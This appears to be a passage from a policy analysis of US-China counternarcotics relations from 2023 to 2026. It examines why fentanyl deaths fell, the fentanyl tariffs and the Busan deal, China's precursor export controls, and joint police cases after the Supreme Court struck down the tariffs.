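Users may also have become more careful. Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, which can cause severe wounds. The share of fentanyl powder samples containing xylazine rose from about 20% in early 2022 to almost 40% within two years. In a study of two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people interviewed said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the fall in deaths did. Dasgupta counts 45 states whose death rates peaked before mid-2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. A single shock in 2023 can't explain why death rates in those states peaked when they did, though it could explain why deaths later fell so quickly almost everywhere.

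Liu thinks a supply shock is plausible, but that nobody has shown China caused it. That seems right, and for the months before November 2023 it may even be generous to China. For 2024, Chinese action probably deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much.

Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by about 25,000 in 2024. If Chinese action caused even a tenth of that fall, it saved around 2,500 people in one year, in return for the United States taking a police laboratory off an export list. A reasonable American negotiator could accept that trade without proof. It is harder to know whether to make another concession, because neither government can show the other what effect the last one had.

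### What would separate the explanations

Some measurements would come out differently depending on the cause.

| Measurement | If China cut precursors | If the Sinaloa cartel cut production | If demand shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of precursors in Mexico | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Purity of fentanyl in Canada | Falls along with American purity | Changes little | Changes little |
| American price per gram of pure fentanyl | Rises | Rises | Flat or falling |

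The price of precursors would be the most useful evidence, because a Chinese crackdown should push it up and the other two causes should push it down. Undercover agents who pose as buyers presumably know what sellers were charging in 2023, so the DEA may already have some of this data.

Canadian evidence is mixed so far. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, but average purity stayed high until early 2024, according to Dasgupta and colleagues. The shortage therefore can't have caused the early part of the decline in deaths. In British Columbia, where community services test drugs for the people who use them, higher fentanyl concentrations were associated with more deaths, but the strength of the association varied widely between districts.

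American researchers struggle to make these comparisons because the DEA stopped giving outside analysts detailed data on drug prices and purity in 2017. Midgette and Reuter want the government to restore that access and to test wastewater, which would show how much fentanyl a city consumes regardless of how much police seize. China could help by publishing the month and place of each company closure and arrest since the start of 2023. A cluster of cases in spring 2023 would make Humphreys's theory plausible again.

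Urine concentrations of fentanyl in the western United States more than tripled between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, to about 50% above their level at the start of 2023. Tanz and colleagues link the increase to a shift from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that deaths rose in several neighbouring counties of Arizona and New Mexico in the year to March 2026, even as the national total fell. If Mexican producers can supply much stronger fentanyl to one region, any precursor shortage has probably ended for at least some of them.

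## 2025: tariffs as the price of cooperation

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, when fentanyl deaths had been falling for about a year and a half. On 1 February he put an extra duty on all imports from China and said he would remove it once China had done enough about fentanyl. He doubled the duty in March and halved it in November. Between those changes, China placed more chemicals under control, though specialists disagree about how much the duty influenced that decision.

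### The duty of February and its doubling in March

Trump imposed the 10% duty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign trade during a declared emergency. He didn't need Congress, and the duty took effect three days after he signed the order. The White House's *Imposing Duties to Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* described the emergency as China's failure to arrest or intercept precursor suppliers, money launderers and drugs.

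Trump also accused the Chinese Communist Party of subsidising companies that export fentanyl and precursors. He wrote that China had the police and surveillance to curb the trade but "simply is unwilling to do so". The State Department had been more careful, saying, as Liu notes, that it had no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States. The subsidy accusation and the State Department's statement could both be true, because a government can reward chemical exports in general without directing drug shipments.

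In the order, Trump reserved the right to raise the duty if China retaliated, and promised to remove it once he determined that China had taken "sufficient action to alleviate the crisis". He didn't say what would be sufficient, so Chinese officials didn't know how many arrests or new controls would end the duty.

The order also gave China no credit for its actions in 2024. In December 2024 the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, said that China had controlled 55 substances since the Woodside summit and taken enforcement action against more than 300 Chinese citizens, according to Zha's *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*. The two governments had announced only a handful of arrests, so the 300 probably includes people whom Chinese authorities fined or warned.

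While the United States was taxing all Chinese goods because of precursors, it was weakening its own work against them in Mexico, where most of them end up. Liu reports that a freeze on foreign aid temporarily halted State Department programmes there, including some for intercepting precursors and dismantling laboratories.

Trump had ordered duties of 25% on Canada and Mexico on the same day, then gave both countries a month to meet his demands. Canada adopted a large package of measures against fentanyl, and Mexico carried out a series of police actions. China took no further action on drugs and responded with its own tariffs, as Felbab-Brown wrote in *The Fentanyl Crisis* (2025).

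On 3 March Trump raised the duty on China to 20%. The Federal Register's *Further Amendment to Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025) gives two reasons: China had not taken "adequate steps", and the crisis had not "abated". Deaths from synthetic opioids had fallen by about a third in 2024, so the second reason is true only in the sense that the crisis was still severe. The next day he dismissed Canada's and Mexico's efforts as inadequate and imposed the 25% duties on both countries, although he later exempted many of their goods. Chinese officials could see that quick compliance had not protected two American allies, which can't have encouraged them to try it.

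### China's white paper

China's State Council Information Office published the government's defence on 4 March, the day the higher duty took effect. It wrote that China had found no case of anyone smuggling fentanyl-type drugs abroad since the 2019 ban. It also described a daily hotline between Chinese narcotics police and American agencies, and a July 2024 meeting in the United States between senior officials from the Counternarcotics Working Group.

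It also reported that no Chinese company had applied to export any of the five fentanyl precursors then under control. This suggests that hardly anyone in China exports these chemicals legally, but it doesn't show how much sellers smuggle out, since traffickers don't apply for permits. The lack of applications also limits one of the tests that Liu proposes for Chinese enforcement, the number of export licences refused. If nobody applies, that number stays at zero, however much leaves the country in mislabelled parcels.

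In another passage, the Chinese government wrote that work on controlling two more fentanyl precursors, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, was already "underway". The United Nations had put both under international control in 2024. This passage later mattered in the argument about tariffs.

The Chinese government said it was willing to cooperate with the United States on the basis of "equality and mutual respect" but opposed unreasonable pressure. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson was harsher the same day, accusing Washington of "pressuring, threatening and blackmailing China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the White Paper*, 2025).

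Unlike in 2022, China did not announce a suspension, so its officials could say that they had never stopped cooperating. But the working group "rapidly disintegrated" after the tariffs, according to *Trump Tries Old Tactic With China On Fentanyl*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, and American officials lost the meetings where they used to press their requests.

### The truce and the summer controls

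In April Trump added what he called reciprocal duties on imports from most countries. China retaliated, and tariffs between the two countries rose as high as 145%. At talks in Switzerland in May they agreed to a truce. Each suspended most of its new duties for 90 days and kept a 10% duty, and in August they extended the truce for another 90 days, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

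The May truce left the 20% fentanyl duty in place. In announcing the truce, the United States said that both sides had agreed to take "aggressive actions" against the flow of fentanyl and precursors to North America, according to Ma's *US should change the narrative about the opioid crisis*. The truce made the fentanyl duty easier to bargain over, because it was now the largest part of the tariffs Trump had added that year and the only part with a stated remedy.

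On 19 June China announced that it would control nitazenes, the other main family of synthetic opioids, as a whole class from 1 July. Wang (2025), in *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*, quotes a narcotics official as saying that new substitutes had appeared for the substances China had placed under control a year earlier. China used a generic definition, as it had with fentanyl in 2019, according to UNODC's *Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues* (2025).

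A day later, six Chinese agencies issued a notice controlling the two precursors mentioned in the white paper, effective 20 July. ChemRadar's *China Imposes Emergency Controls on Two Precursor Chemicals* (2025) describes this as China meeting its treaty obligations. The notice brought all seven fentanyl precursors on the international lists under Chinese control.

CNN (2025) reported that China's police minister, Wang Xiaohong, met the new American ambassador, David Perdue, on the day of the nitazene announcement and told him that China was open to more "practical cooperation". Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told CNN that Chinese officials might be hoping for a package deal covering trade and drugs, and wanted Trump to visit China that year. But when asked whether the new controls were a response to American demands, a Chinese spokesperson said the United States should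 "correct its wrongdoing".

If China hoped for a reward for the new controls, it did not get one that summer. The White House did not answer CNN's questions about them, and the duty stayed at 20% for another four months.

### The exchange in Busan

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Fentanyl was one item in a large trade deal, and the promises about it were much vaguer than the rest. The table gives the main Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

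| China's promise | Amount or time limit |
|---|---|
| Buy American soybeans | 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| Suspend the export controls on rare earths announced on 9 October | One year |
| Stop shipping "certain designated chemicals" to North America | None, and no chemicals named |
| Strictly control exports of "certain other chemicals" to all destinations | None, and no chemicals named |

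In return, the United States agreed to cut the fentanyl duty to 10% and to keep the higher reciprocal duties suspended until 10 November 2026. It also suspended for a year its measures against Chinese shipping and a rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies part-owned by firms on the Entity List.

China said even less about the drug agreement. Its Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting did not mention fentanyl, and its Commerce Ministry said only that the two sides had "reached consensus" on counternarcotics cooperation, NDTV reported. The embassy in Washington added that the United States needed to take "concrete actions to create necessary conditions for the cooperation".

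The two governments also understood the minerals part of the deal differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and certain other minerals, which would in effect remove controls dating back to 2023. China had agreed only to suspend its October measures for one year and ease its review of some other licences, according to Hogan Lovells' *Trump-Xi meeting calmed U.S.-China trade tensions with initial agreements*. Since the two sides disagreed about minerals, which they had discussed in detail, they could easily disagree about what counts as "significant measures" against fentanyl.

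Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new working group would settle the details on drugs. Republicans had long derided such groups. In 2023 JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, and other lawmakers wrote that the United States should lift sanctions only after China stopped producing precursors. The Trump administration had also insisted that its penalties would stay until China proved it was cracking down, but it now agreed to halve the duty based on a promise. Bessent called the cut "a show of good faith", according to NTD's *US Reduces Fentanyl Tariff on China to 10 Percent After Trump–Xi Talks* (2025).

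Henrietta Levin, who worked on China at Joe Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that China had sold counternarcotics cooperation to the United States at least three times in a decade. She wondered how often Beijing could keep selling the same "half-hearted commitment".

Levin's complaint about the promise is fair, but the American concession was different this time. In 2023 the United States gave up a sanction that it had imposed for an unrelated reason. In 2025 it halved a tariff that it had created nine months earlier to get China's cooperation on fentanyl, so even after Busan Chinese goods bore a 10% fentanyl duty that had not existed in January. This concession was easy for American negotiators to make, though American importers had been paying the tariff since February.

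Like the United States, China undid its March tariff increases and kept its February ones. It dropped the tariffs on American farm goods that it had announced since 4 March, when the higher US duty took effect. It kept duties of 10% to 15% on American oil, gas, coal, farm machinery and trucks, which appear to be its answer to the original duty in February.

### What the cut was worth on a $100 import

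On 4 November Trump signed the order cutting the fentanyl duty from 20% to 10%, effective 10 November. Many Chinese goods also faced a 10% reciprocal duty and a 25% duty under Section 301, a US trade law that allows penalties for unfair foreign practices. Customs charges each duty on the value of the goods, so the rates add up.

| Duty on a $100 import | Before 10 November 2025 | From 10 November 2025 |
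|---|---|---|
| Section 301 | $25 | $25 |
| Reciprocal | $10 | $10 |
| Fentanyl | $20 | $10 |
| Total duty | $55 | $45 |
| Cost including duty | $155 | $145 |

The importer saves $10, which is 18% of the duty but only about 6.5% of the total cost. Any ordinary customs duty on the product is extra in both cases.

The effect was larger on goods exempt from the other duties. Computers and smartphones, among China's most valuable exports to the United States, were exempt from the reciprocal duty but not from the fentanyl duty, which had almost no exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells. The tariff on a $100 phone with no Section 301 duty fell from $20 to $10. EY's *White House issues Executive Order formalizing trade truce with China* (2025) puts tariffs on most Chinese goods after the cut at 10% to 45%. Trump said the average fell from 57% to 47%, according to KSL's *Trump shaves China tariffs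 in deal with Xi on fentanyl, rare earths*.

The table also shows that even perfect Chinese compliance on drugs would have cut the tariff on the $100 import by only another $10, because the remaining $35 had nothing to do with fentanyl.

### The licence rule for thirteen chemicals

On 10 November, the day the duty fell, China's Commerce Ministry and four other agencies added 13 entries to a list of chemicals that need a licence for export to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Exports of the same chemicals to any other country need no licence. Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* (2025), named after the city where negotiators prepared the Busan summit, includes a translation.

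China had long required licences to export drug-making chemicals to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. In November it extended the requirement to the United States, Mexico and Canada, with a separate list of chemicals for those three countries. ChemRadar's *Attention for Exports to the U.S., Mexico, and Canada* (2025) lists all 13 entries. Eleven are single chemicals, one covers several kinds of chemical variant of 4-AP, and one covers several kinds of variant of 4-piperidone.

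The two family entries are the most valuable part of the rule because they cover many of the close variants that sellers would otherwise switch to. In September 2024, Hua Zhendong of the police ministry's narcotics laboratory told CNN that fentanyl could be made from thousands of substances and that China could "only passively follow behind". The family entries let China restrict some variants in advance, at least for exports to three countries.

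According to China Daily's *Control of precursor chemical exports tightened* (2025), an exporter applying for a licence must submit either a certificate from the importing country's authorities that the use is legal, or a guarantee from the importer. Chinese police and commerce officials then review the document. The guarantee is the weak point, because a front company for a Mexican cartel would readily provide one.

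The licence requirement also covers only certain destinations, so a seller can ship a listed chemical to Guatemala or Europe without a licence, and someone else can forward it to Mexico.

This rule doesn't quite match what the White House said China had promised. China was supposed to "stop the shipment" of some chemicals to North America, but a licence requirement lets shipments continue if officials approve them. China was also supposed to control other chemicals "to all destinations in the world", but the November rule doesn't do this. American officials may have been counting the seven internationally listed precursors, which China already controlled, in which case it had met that part of the promise before making it.

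The rule is also narrower than scheduling, because it covers only exports, and easier to undo, because the ministries would need only to take three countries off a list. But it has no expiry date, whereas much of the Busan trade deal lasted one year.

On the same day, the office of China's narcotics commission published a notice urging companies that deal in unlisted precursors and equipment to keep records and "strictly verify overseas buyers". These measures are close to the customer checks that American officials had requested since at least 2021, but they were voluntary. The office also warned against "high-value orders" and "sample testing" as disguised inducements, which seems to describe the methods of undercover American agents. It told Chinese citizens to ask their embassies for help if foreign police acted unlawfully.

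### Kash Patel's visit to Beijing

FBI Director Kash Patel flew to Beijing on 7 November and held talks the next day. Neither government announced the trip. *FBI chief visited China to talk fentanyl, law enforcement, sources say* (Chen and Slodkowski, 2025) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the trip on 10 November, said he was not aware of it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Patel had met Xu Datong, a vice minister of public security. Patel said his visit was the first by an FBI director in more than ten years.

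The visit reopened senior police contact in the week the tariff fell. At the White House on 12 November, Patel said China had "fully designated and listed all 13 precursors utilized to make fentanyl" and had also agreed to control "seven chemical subsidiaries", according to Reuters. He gave no further details.

The figure of 13 fentanyl precursors matches the number of entries on the new export list, not a fixed set of chemicals. Two of the entries are whole families, and the list does not include the seven precursors under international control.

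The seven "subsidiaries" are harder to explain. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says China agreed to stop production of fentanyl ingredients* (2025) describes them as companies. But Patel said the subsidiaries were used to produce the drug, and seven is also the number of internationally listed precursors, so he may have meant chemicals. If so, China had already finished in July what he presented as a new promise. The headline is also wrong about the rule, which restricts some exports but does not ban making the chemicals.

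### How the United States could enforce the deal

Trump's order of 4 November, published in the Federal Register as *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the State Department and the Treasury, to monitor whether China keeps its commitments and report to the president "from time to time". If China does not keep them, the president "may modify this order as necessary".

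This left the duty to the president's discretion. Trump set no reporting dates, no threshold for failure and no procedure for hearing China's side. He could have raised the duty after a year of good cooperation or left it alone after a year of poor cooperation. A flexible threat has some use, because China can't do just enough to meet a fixed target. But the reward was equally uncertain, so an official in Beijing arguing for a burdensome crackdown could not tell colleagues what China would get in return.

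Bessent said on 2 November that the United States would set "very strict quantitative criteria" and review them in six or twelve months, after which the duty could go up or down. The order Trump signed two days later contained no such criteria.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argued that the remaining 10% duty gave Washington leverage to make China follow through. But Reuters pointed out that restoring the full duty could endanger the wider truce and Trump's planned visit to China in April. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for cars and weapons. Including fentanyl in a large trade deal got it the attention of both presidents, but it also meant that the United States could lose soybean sales and mineral supplies if it punished China for failing to act on fentanyl.

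American officials could check at once whether China had issued a list, and it had. They could also ask for the number of licence applications, refusals and customs seizures, though the white paper suggests there might be few applications to count. The flow of precursors is harder to measure, because sellers label them as other goods and send them through third countries. Bessent hoped for "a dramatic drop in fentanyl deaths", but that would have been a poor test of Chinese conduct, since researchers still disagree about why deaths had fallen before.

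Payments might have been a better measure. In June 2025 the US Treasury acted against three Mexican financial institutions over opioid money. It said that CIBanco had processed more than $2.1 million between 2021 and 2024 from Mexican companies to Chinese companies that shipped precursors. It reported more than $1.5 million in similar payments through Intercam and more than $1 million through Vector. Liu cautions that the Treasury did not publish the evidence behind these findings. Still, if American officials can trace such payments, they can count them before and after a Chinese promise without relying on Chinese statistics.

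These sums are also tiny compared with the trade the tariff covered. A duty on all Chinese goods puts pressure on Beijing, but it does not identify any individual supplier, as Liu says, and it hardly affects them.

### Did the tariffs speed up Chinese controls?

Supporters of the tariffs can point to the three regulatory steps China took in the nine months after the first duty, including one that went beyond its treaty obligations. Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the tariffs had worked as leverage, provided China kept the agreement "this time". Liu thinks the pressure may have accelerated the new controls. The dates support this much better for one step than for the other two.

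For the two precursors controlled in July, the tariff was almost certainly not the original reason. The 2024 UN listing obliged China to act, and work had begun by March 2025, according to that month's white paper. The European Commission adopted rules on the same two chemicals on 21 May, a month before China's notice, according to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), although the European Union faced no American duty over fentanyl. China did move faster than it had with the three precursors that the UN listed in March 2022, which took it two and a half years to control, but fifteen months of that delay fell within the suspension. The tariff might have brought the notice forward by a few months, but nobody outside the Chinese government can tell.

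Nitazenes are a similar case. Felbab-Brown told CNN that China was already preparing to control them as a class in autumn 2024, before Trump took office. She called the summer 2025 announcements "clever maneuvering". In her view, China could offer the same steps again because the Trump administration had "reset the clock" and ignored what China had promised Biden. If she is right, the tariff let China get credit twice for one concession.

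The licence rule of November fits the claim about leverage much better. China had given no public sign of it before Busan, the UN did not require it, and the ministries issued it eleven days after the summit, on the day the duty fell. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai described China's measures that week as a way "to implement what they agreed to at the summit". The exchange was clearly transactional, but it is uncertain how much the fentanyl duty contributed, because China also got relief on shipping and technology in the same deal.

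The 2024 controls followed the removal of one police institute from the Entity List, and nobody knows whether a similarly small concession in 2025 would have produced the licence rule.

### Did they damage cooperation?

China complains that the tariffs undermined the cooperation they were supposed to produce. In March 2025, Felbab-Brown predicted in the Brookings paper that large tariffs would "likely eviscerate" cooperation and return the two countries to the noncooperation of 2021 to 2023.

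The forecast was right about the talks, as the working group stopped functioning and the only meetings mentioned in China Daily's November 2025 summary of recent cooperation were held in 2024. But it was too pessimistic about other cooperation. China continued to control substances, and in February 2025, the month the duty began, an American tip led the Chinese coast guard to a boat full of methamphetamine.

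The few available Chinese enforcement figures don't suggest that tariff pressure led to a crackdown. The white paper counted more than 140,000 online drug advertisements that authorities had blocked or removed by June 2024. The Chinese embassy later gave a total of about 160,000 for October 2023 to August 2025. If these figures belong to the same series, the authorities removed about seven times as many advertisements by June 2024 as in the following fourteen months. Removals may have slowed because fewer advertisements were left, and the slowdown may have begun before the tariff.

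In its complaint, China also leaves out its own part in the result. The tariff did not prevent Chinese police from answering messages or attending meetings, so if they stopped, it was because their government chose to respond that way, as it had in 2022. An American official could reasonably say that China was punishing the United States for asking for cooperation, though a Chinese official could reply that the request came with a 20% tariff.

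Ryan Hass of Brookings told CNN that law enforcement cooperation would probably falter unless Washington publicly recognised Chinese steps and responded to China's concerns. Events in the four months between the July controls and Busan only partly support this. Washington offered no public recognition and the talks did not resume, but China did not withdraw the controls.

### Lists and enforcement

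Specialists who disagree about tariffs tend to agree that listing more chemicals is not enough. In *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China*, a set of short essays for War on the Rocks, Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues (2025) considered what the United States should ask for next. Felbab-Brown argued that the Busan deal left out the most important problem, the unlisted precursors that Chinese companies sell to criminal groups, and that old gaps in Chinese law still limited what the police could do.

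David Luckey of RAND, an American research organisation, told CNN that listing chemicals was "one step of many" and that it would be better to stop Chinese companies from selling to Mexican criminals. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that China's promises at Busan left out several actions "that would have a real effect".

The family entries in the November rule address part of this criticism, because they cover some chemicals that no list had named. They don't address the legal point, since a Chinese company that sold an uncovered chemical to a known trafficker, with a recipe attached, was in much the same legal position at the end of 2025 as at the start.

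Neither government published figures showing whether the new rule changed what left Chinese ports. China's police ministry said it had seized more than 1,400 tonnes of precursors and solved 151 related cases in 2024, before any fentanyl tariff. The same figures for 2025 and 2026, with the share bound for North America, would allow a simple test of the tariff's effect on enforcement.

Bessent's six-month review would have come in May 2026. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the tariff he meant to adjust, and the American account of that month's summit in Beijing recorded only "progress in ending the flow of fentanyl precursors", according to Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High*.

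## 2026: cooperation after the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs gives a president no power to impose them. The law dates from 1977 and does not mention tariffs (Sedensky 2026, *What to know about the Supreme Court ruling on Trump's tariffs*). The ruling ended both the fentanyl duty on Chinese goods, which Trump had halved to 10% after the Busan summit, and the 10% reciprocal duty.

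China therefore got the rest of the relief it had bargained for at Busan without giving anything in return, and Trump lost the power to raise the duty again if China failed to deliver. If Chinese officials had been cooperating only to get rid of the duty, their cooperation should have declined from late February onwards, but it seems to have increased.

### The duties that remained

Four days after the ruling, Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a duty on almost all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a duty of up to 15% for 150 days and does not let the president single out countries, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Trump Tariff Tracker*. Washington therefore could not use it to punish China over fentanyl.

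When it expired on 24 July, the United States replaced it with a 12.5% duty on Chinese goods under Section 301. The stated reason, that China does not ban imports made with forced labour, was unrelated to drugs. The table updates the earlier example of a $100 import that also bears the older 25% Section 301 duty.

| Period in 2026 | Fentanyl duty | General duty | Total duty, including the older $25 |
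|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 20 February | $10 | $10 (reciprocal) | $45 |
| 24 February to 23 July | None | $10 (Section 122) | $35 |
| From 24 July | None | $12.50 (forced labour) | $37.50 |

Sources disagree about the middle row. The United States Studies Centre records that Trump raised the Section 122 duty to 15%, which would make the total $40. But a week before the duty expired, Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, gave the rate as 10%. China Briefing, a business advisory site, calculated that the July duty raised the tariff on Chinese goods by 2.5 points, which is true only if the earlier rate was 10%.

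The average US tariff on Chinese goods was 36.8% before the ruling, according to a figure cited by China Briefing, and 27.2% on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The two figures may not use exactly the same method, but the fall of almost ten points is about the size of the lost fentanyl duty. The Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* points out that the July duty has a long list of exemptions, which partly explains the fall.

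China did not insist on keeping this windfall. On 19 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he believed China would accept the old rates under a new law "as long as they don't go higher". China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it hoped American tariffs would not exceed the level agreed after Busan. China Briefing interprets that level as a combined 20%, which would allow another 7.5 points on top of the July duty. Chinese officials seem to have cared more about a predictable ceiling on tariffs than about removing the last ten points.

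### Meetings and cases

The first two meetings of the year took place before the ruling, so they can't show how China responded to it. The FBI and the MPS set up their counternarcotics working group in January. The DEA and Chinese agencies then held their intelligence exchange in Colorado Springs, which the DEA announced on 13 February, a week before the court ruled. They discussed online drug advertising, joint cases, chemical controls and money laundering, according to *China, US cut off drug trafficking route* (Yang, 2026).

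The FBI group was a bigger change than the DEA meeting, because the DEA had long handled nearly all drug work with China. The group is one of four that the FBI and the MPS now run. The others cover online fraud, violent crimes against children and fugitives, according to *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a state-linked commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

The strongest evidence that cooperation continued after the ruling is a case from March. A grand jury in Dayton, Ohio, charged six Chinese citizens and two companies in Shandong province with selling fentanyl precursors and cutting agents, the substances dealers use to stretch a drug into more doses. The FBI said that the MPS had supplied intelligence that helped FBI agents understand one of the companies and its network, according to Fox News' *Patel says China to tighten controls on fentanyl chemicals*. In most known cases,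 American agents gave information to Chinese police instead. Fox News reported no arrests in China, however, and the companies had allegedly been selling openly until January.

Chinese police also made the seven arrests in Wuhan that month on a DEA lead. In early April they worked with the DEA against a smuggling route from Liaoning and Guangdong provinces to Florida and Nevada, and the two sides arrested two Chinese and three American suspects.

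On 21 and 22 May the two governments announced that Chinese police had arrested Wei Gong, a chemical company owner, in Tianjin in February. Neither gave the exact date, so the arrest may have come before the ruling. American prosecutors accuse Gong of sending more than ten kilograms of synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, to Georgia and planning to ship more than 1,000 kilograms through the port of Savannah. DEA's *Chinese National Arrested in China* (2026) confirms that the United States supplied the information and quotes the local US attorney thanking the MPS's narcotics bureau.

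FBI Director Kash Patel returned to Beijing in July, and on the 24th he and Wang Xiaohong, the police minister, agreed to deepen cooperation, according to Reuters' *China’s top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). The new 12.5% duty took effect the same day. In early 2025 the working group had collapsed after a new American duty, but this time the police talks went ahead.

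In August a Wuhan court sentenced the Xias, the father and son whom the DEA had reported in June 2023. Xinhua reported that they had organised the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled stimulants for more than 1.69 million yuan, roughly $240,000. Although the drugs were controlled, the court convicted them of "illegal operations", a business offence. In September the two governments announced the Texas case, with 21 arrests in China.

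### How long each case took

| Case | American information | Chinese action | Time between them | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Xias, Wuhan | June 2023 | Sentences, 14 August 2026 | About 38 months | Chinese accounts only |
| Gong, Tianjin | Joint investigation began in 2024 | Arrest, February 2026 | 14 to 25 months | DEA |
| Liaoning and Guangdong | Not given | Arrests, early April 2026 | Unknown | Chinese account only |
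| Texas prison drugs, Hebei | Early May 2026 | 21 arrests, mid-August 2026 | About 3.5 months | DEA |

The table's rows measure different things, so they do not show that Chinese police were getting faster. The Xias' 38 months end at sentencing, while the other periods end at an arrest. According to Xinhua, Chinese police also had a head start in the Texas case from their own investigation.

The working group may still have helped. DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China* (2026) says the group "facilitated" the Texas case and praises "sustained, structured coordination". American agencies have reason to praise an arrangement they set up, but they published these statements under their own names and would be embarrassed if the statements proved false. The DEA confirmed two of the four cases, so the 2026 record is hard to dismiss as Chinese publicity.

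The April case should be the easier of the other two to check, because three of the suspects are Americans and American courts would have records of any charges. The Wuhan case is harder, because only the MPS and the DEA can confirm the date of the tip.

The cases also provide some evidence of which drugs China will act on. The Gong, Xia and Texas cases involved stimulants or synthetic cannabinoids. The clearest fentanyl case of the year, in Ohio, led to charges in the United States but no reported arrests in China. We would expect this pattern if China cooperates where its own law is clear and its own police benefit. It is less encouraging for the United States, which had imposed the tariff because of fentanyl.

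The two sides may also share little information in ordinary weeks. Yang reported in May 2026 that they had exchanged more than 100 intelligence leads since 2024. China had already claimed more than a hundred exchanges in its white paper of March 2025, so either officials were reusing an old figure or the two sides exchanged few leads in the following fourteen months. Zhang (2026), a Chinese historian of drug policy, writes in *Partners needed in war against drugs* that in 2017 China alone shared more than 400 leads on fentanyl purchases and more than 500 on American buyers of other new drugs. Officials may have counted differently in different years, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, the channel carried far fewer tips in 2026 than in 2017, though its cases were better publicised.

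### New controls and legal guidelines

In May 2026, China added three types of fentanyl precursor to the list of chemicals that need a licence for export to the United States, Mexico or Canada. On 22 September, two days before Xi and Trump met at the White House, it added two more, bringing the total to 18, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). In June it also placed 16 more substances under domestic control, China Daily's *China, US keeping drug control on a steady track* (2026) reported.

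Chinese authorities handled other chemicals with warnings. In May they told companies to keep eight chemicals, some of them usable for fentanyl, out of illegal channels. In September they issued a similar notice about tartaric acid and medetomidine, a veterinary sedative. American prosecutors had alleged in the Ohio case that three of the defendants sold medetomidine to a member of Mexico's Gulf Cartel. Six months after that allegation, China's only public response on medetomidine was this warning to its industry.

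The legal guidelines may matter more than the lists. Shortly before the September summit, China's supreme court, its chief prosecution office and the MPS jointly set thresholds for conviction and sentencing in fentanyl cases and defined which substances count as fentanyl-related, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prosecutors can bring cases more easily when they know how many grams justify which sentence, and such guidelines are awkward to withdraw during a diplomatic quarrel.

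It is unclear whether China has closed the old legal gap over unlisted chemicals. The Congressional Research Service mentions "other legal changes" but does not list a new offence of selling such chemicals to traffickers. The Texas case gives some hope because, as the Phoenix commentary points out, Chinese police pursued unlisted chemicals at an American request, after rarely mentioning them in earlier joint cases. But the Chinese charges are still unknown.

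### Why the cooperation continued

Cooperation may have become routine. Most of the arrests and the July talks came in months without a summit, and officials on both sides can now reach each other through several groups. Cooperation also continued despite some provocations. In December 2025 Trump designated illicit fentanyl and its main precursors as weapons of mass destruction, and the FBI and the MPS set up their working group the following month. Zhang cites the return of cooperation after each break as proof of its "resilience". But the same article lists a break after the Entity List decision, another after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a disruption after the 2025 tariffs. The channel recovered from all three within about five years, so it is resilient in a sense, but American police could not have relied on it during any of those periods.

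The summit calendar explains the control lists better. China expanded its export controls eleven days after Busan, again around the Beijing summit in May, and again two days before the Washington summit. Publicity about joint cases followed the calendar too. The MPS announced the Liaoning and Guangdong case on 11 May, about a month after the arrests and two days before Trump was in Beijing. The two governments announced the Texas arrests on consecutive days about two weeks before the September summit, so the Americans evidently wanted good news as well. After that summit, China listed "visible results" in drug enforcement among its eight agreed outcomes, according to the Phoenix commentary.

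The arrests matched the summit calendar less closely. Police made them in February, March, early April and mid-August, when no summit was days away. But Trump and Xi had meetings planned for May, September and November, so nearly all the events of 2026 fell within three months of one of them. We therefore can't tell from 2026 what Chinese police would do in a year without summits.

The United States also kept other leverage after the ruling. The shipping and export-control concessions it made at Busan ran until 10 November 2026, and China had reason to keep its side of the deal while they were due for renewal. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Washington was unlikely to risk the whole truce over a slow drug investigation.

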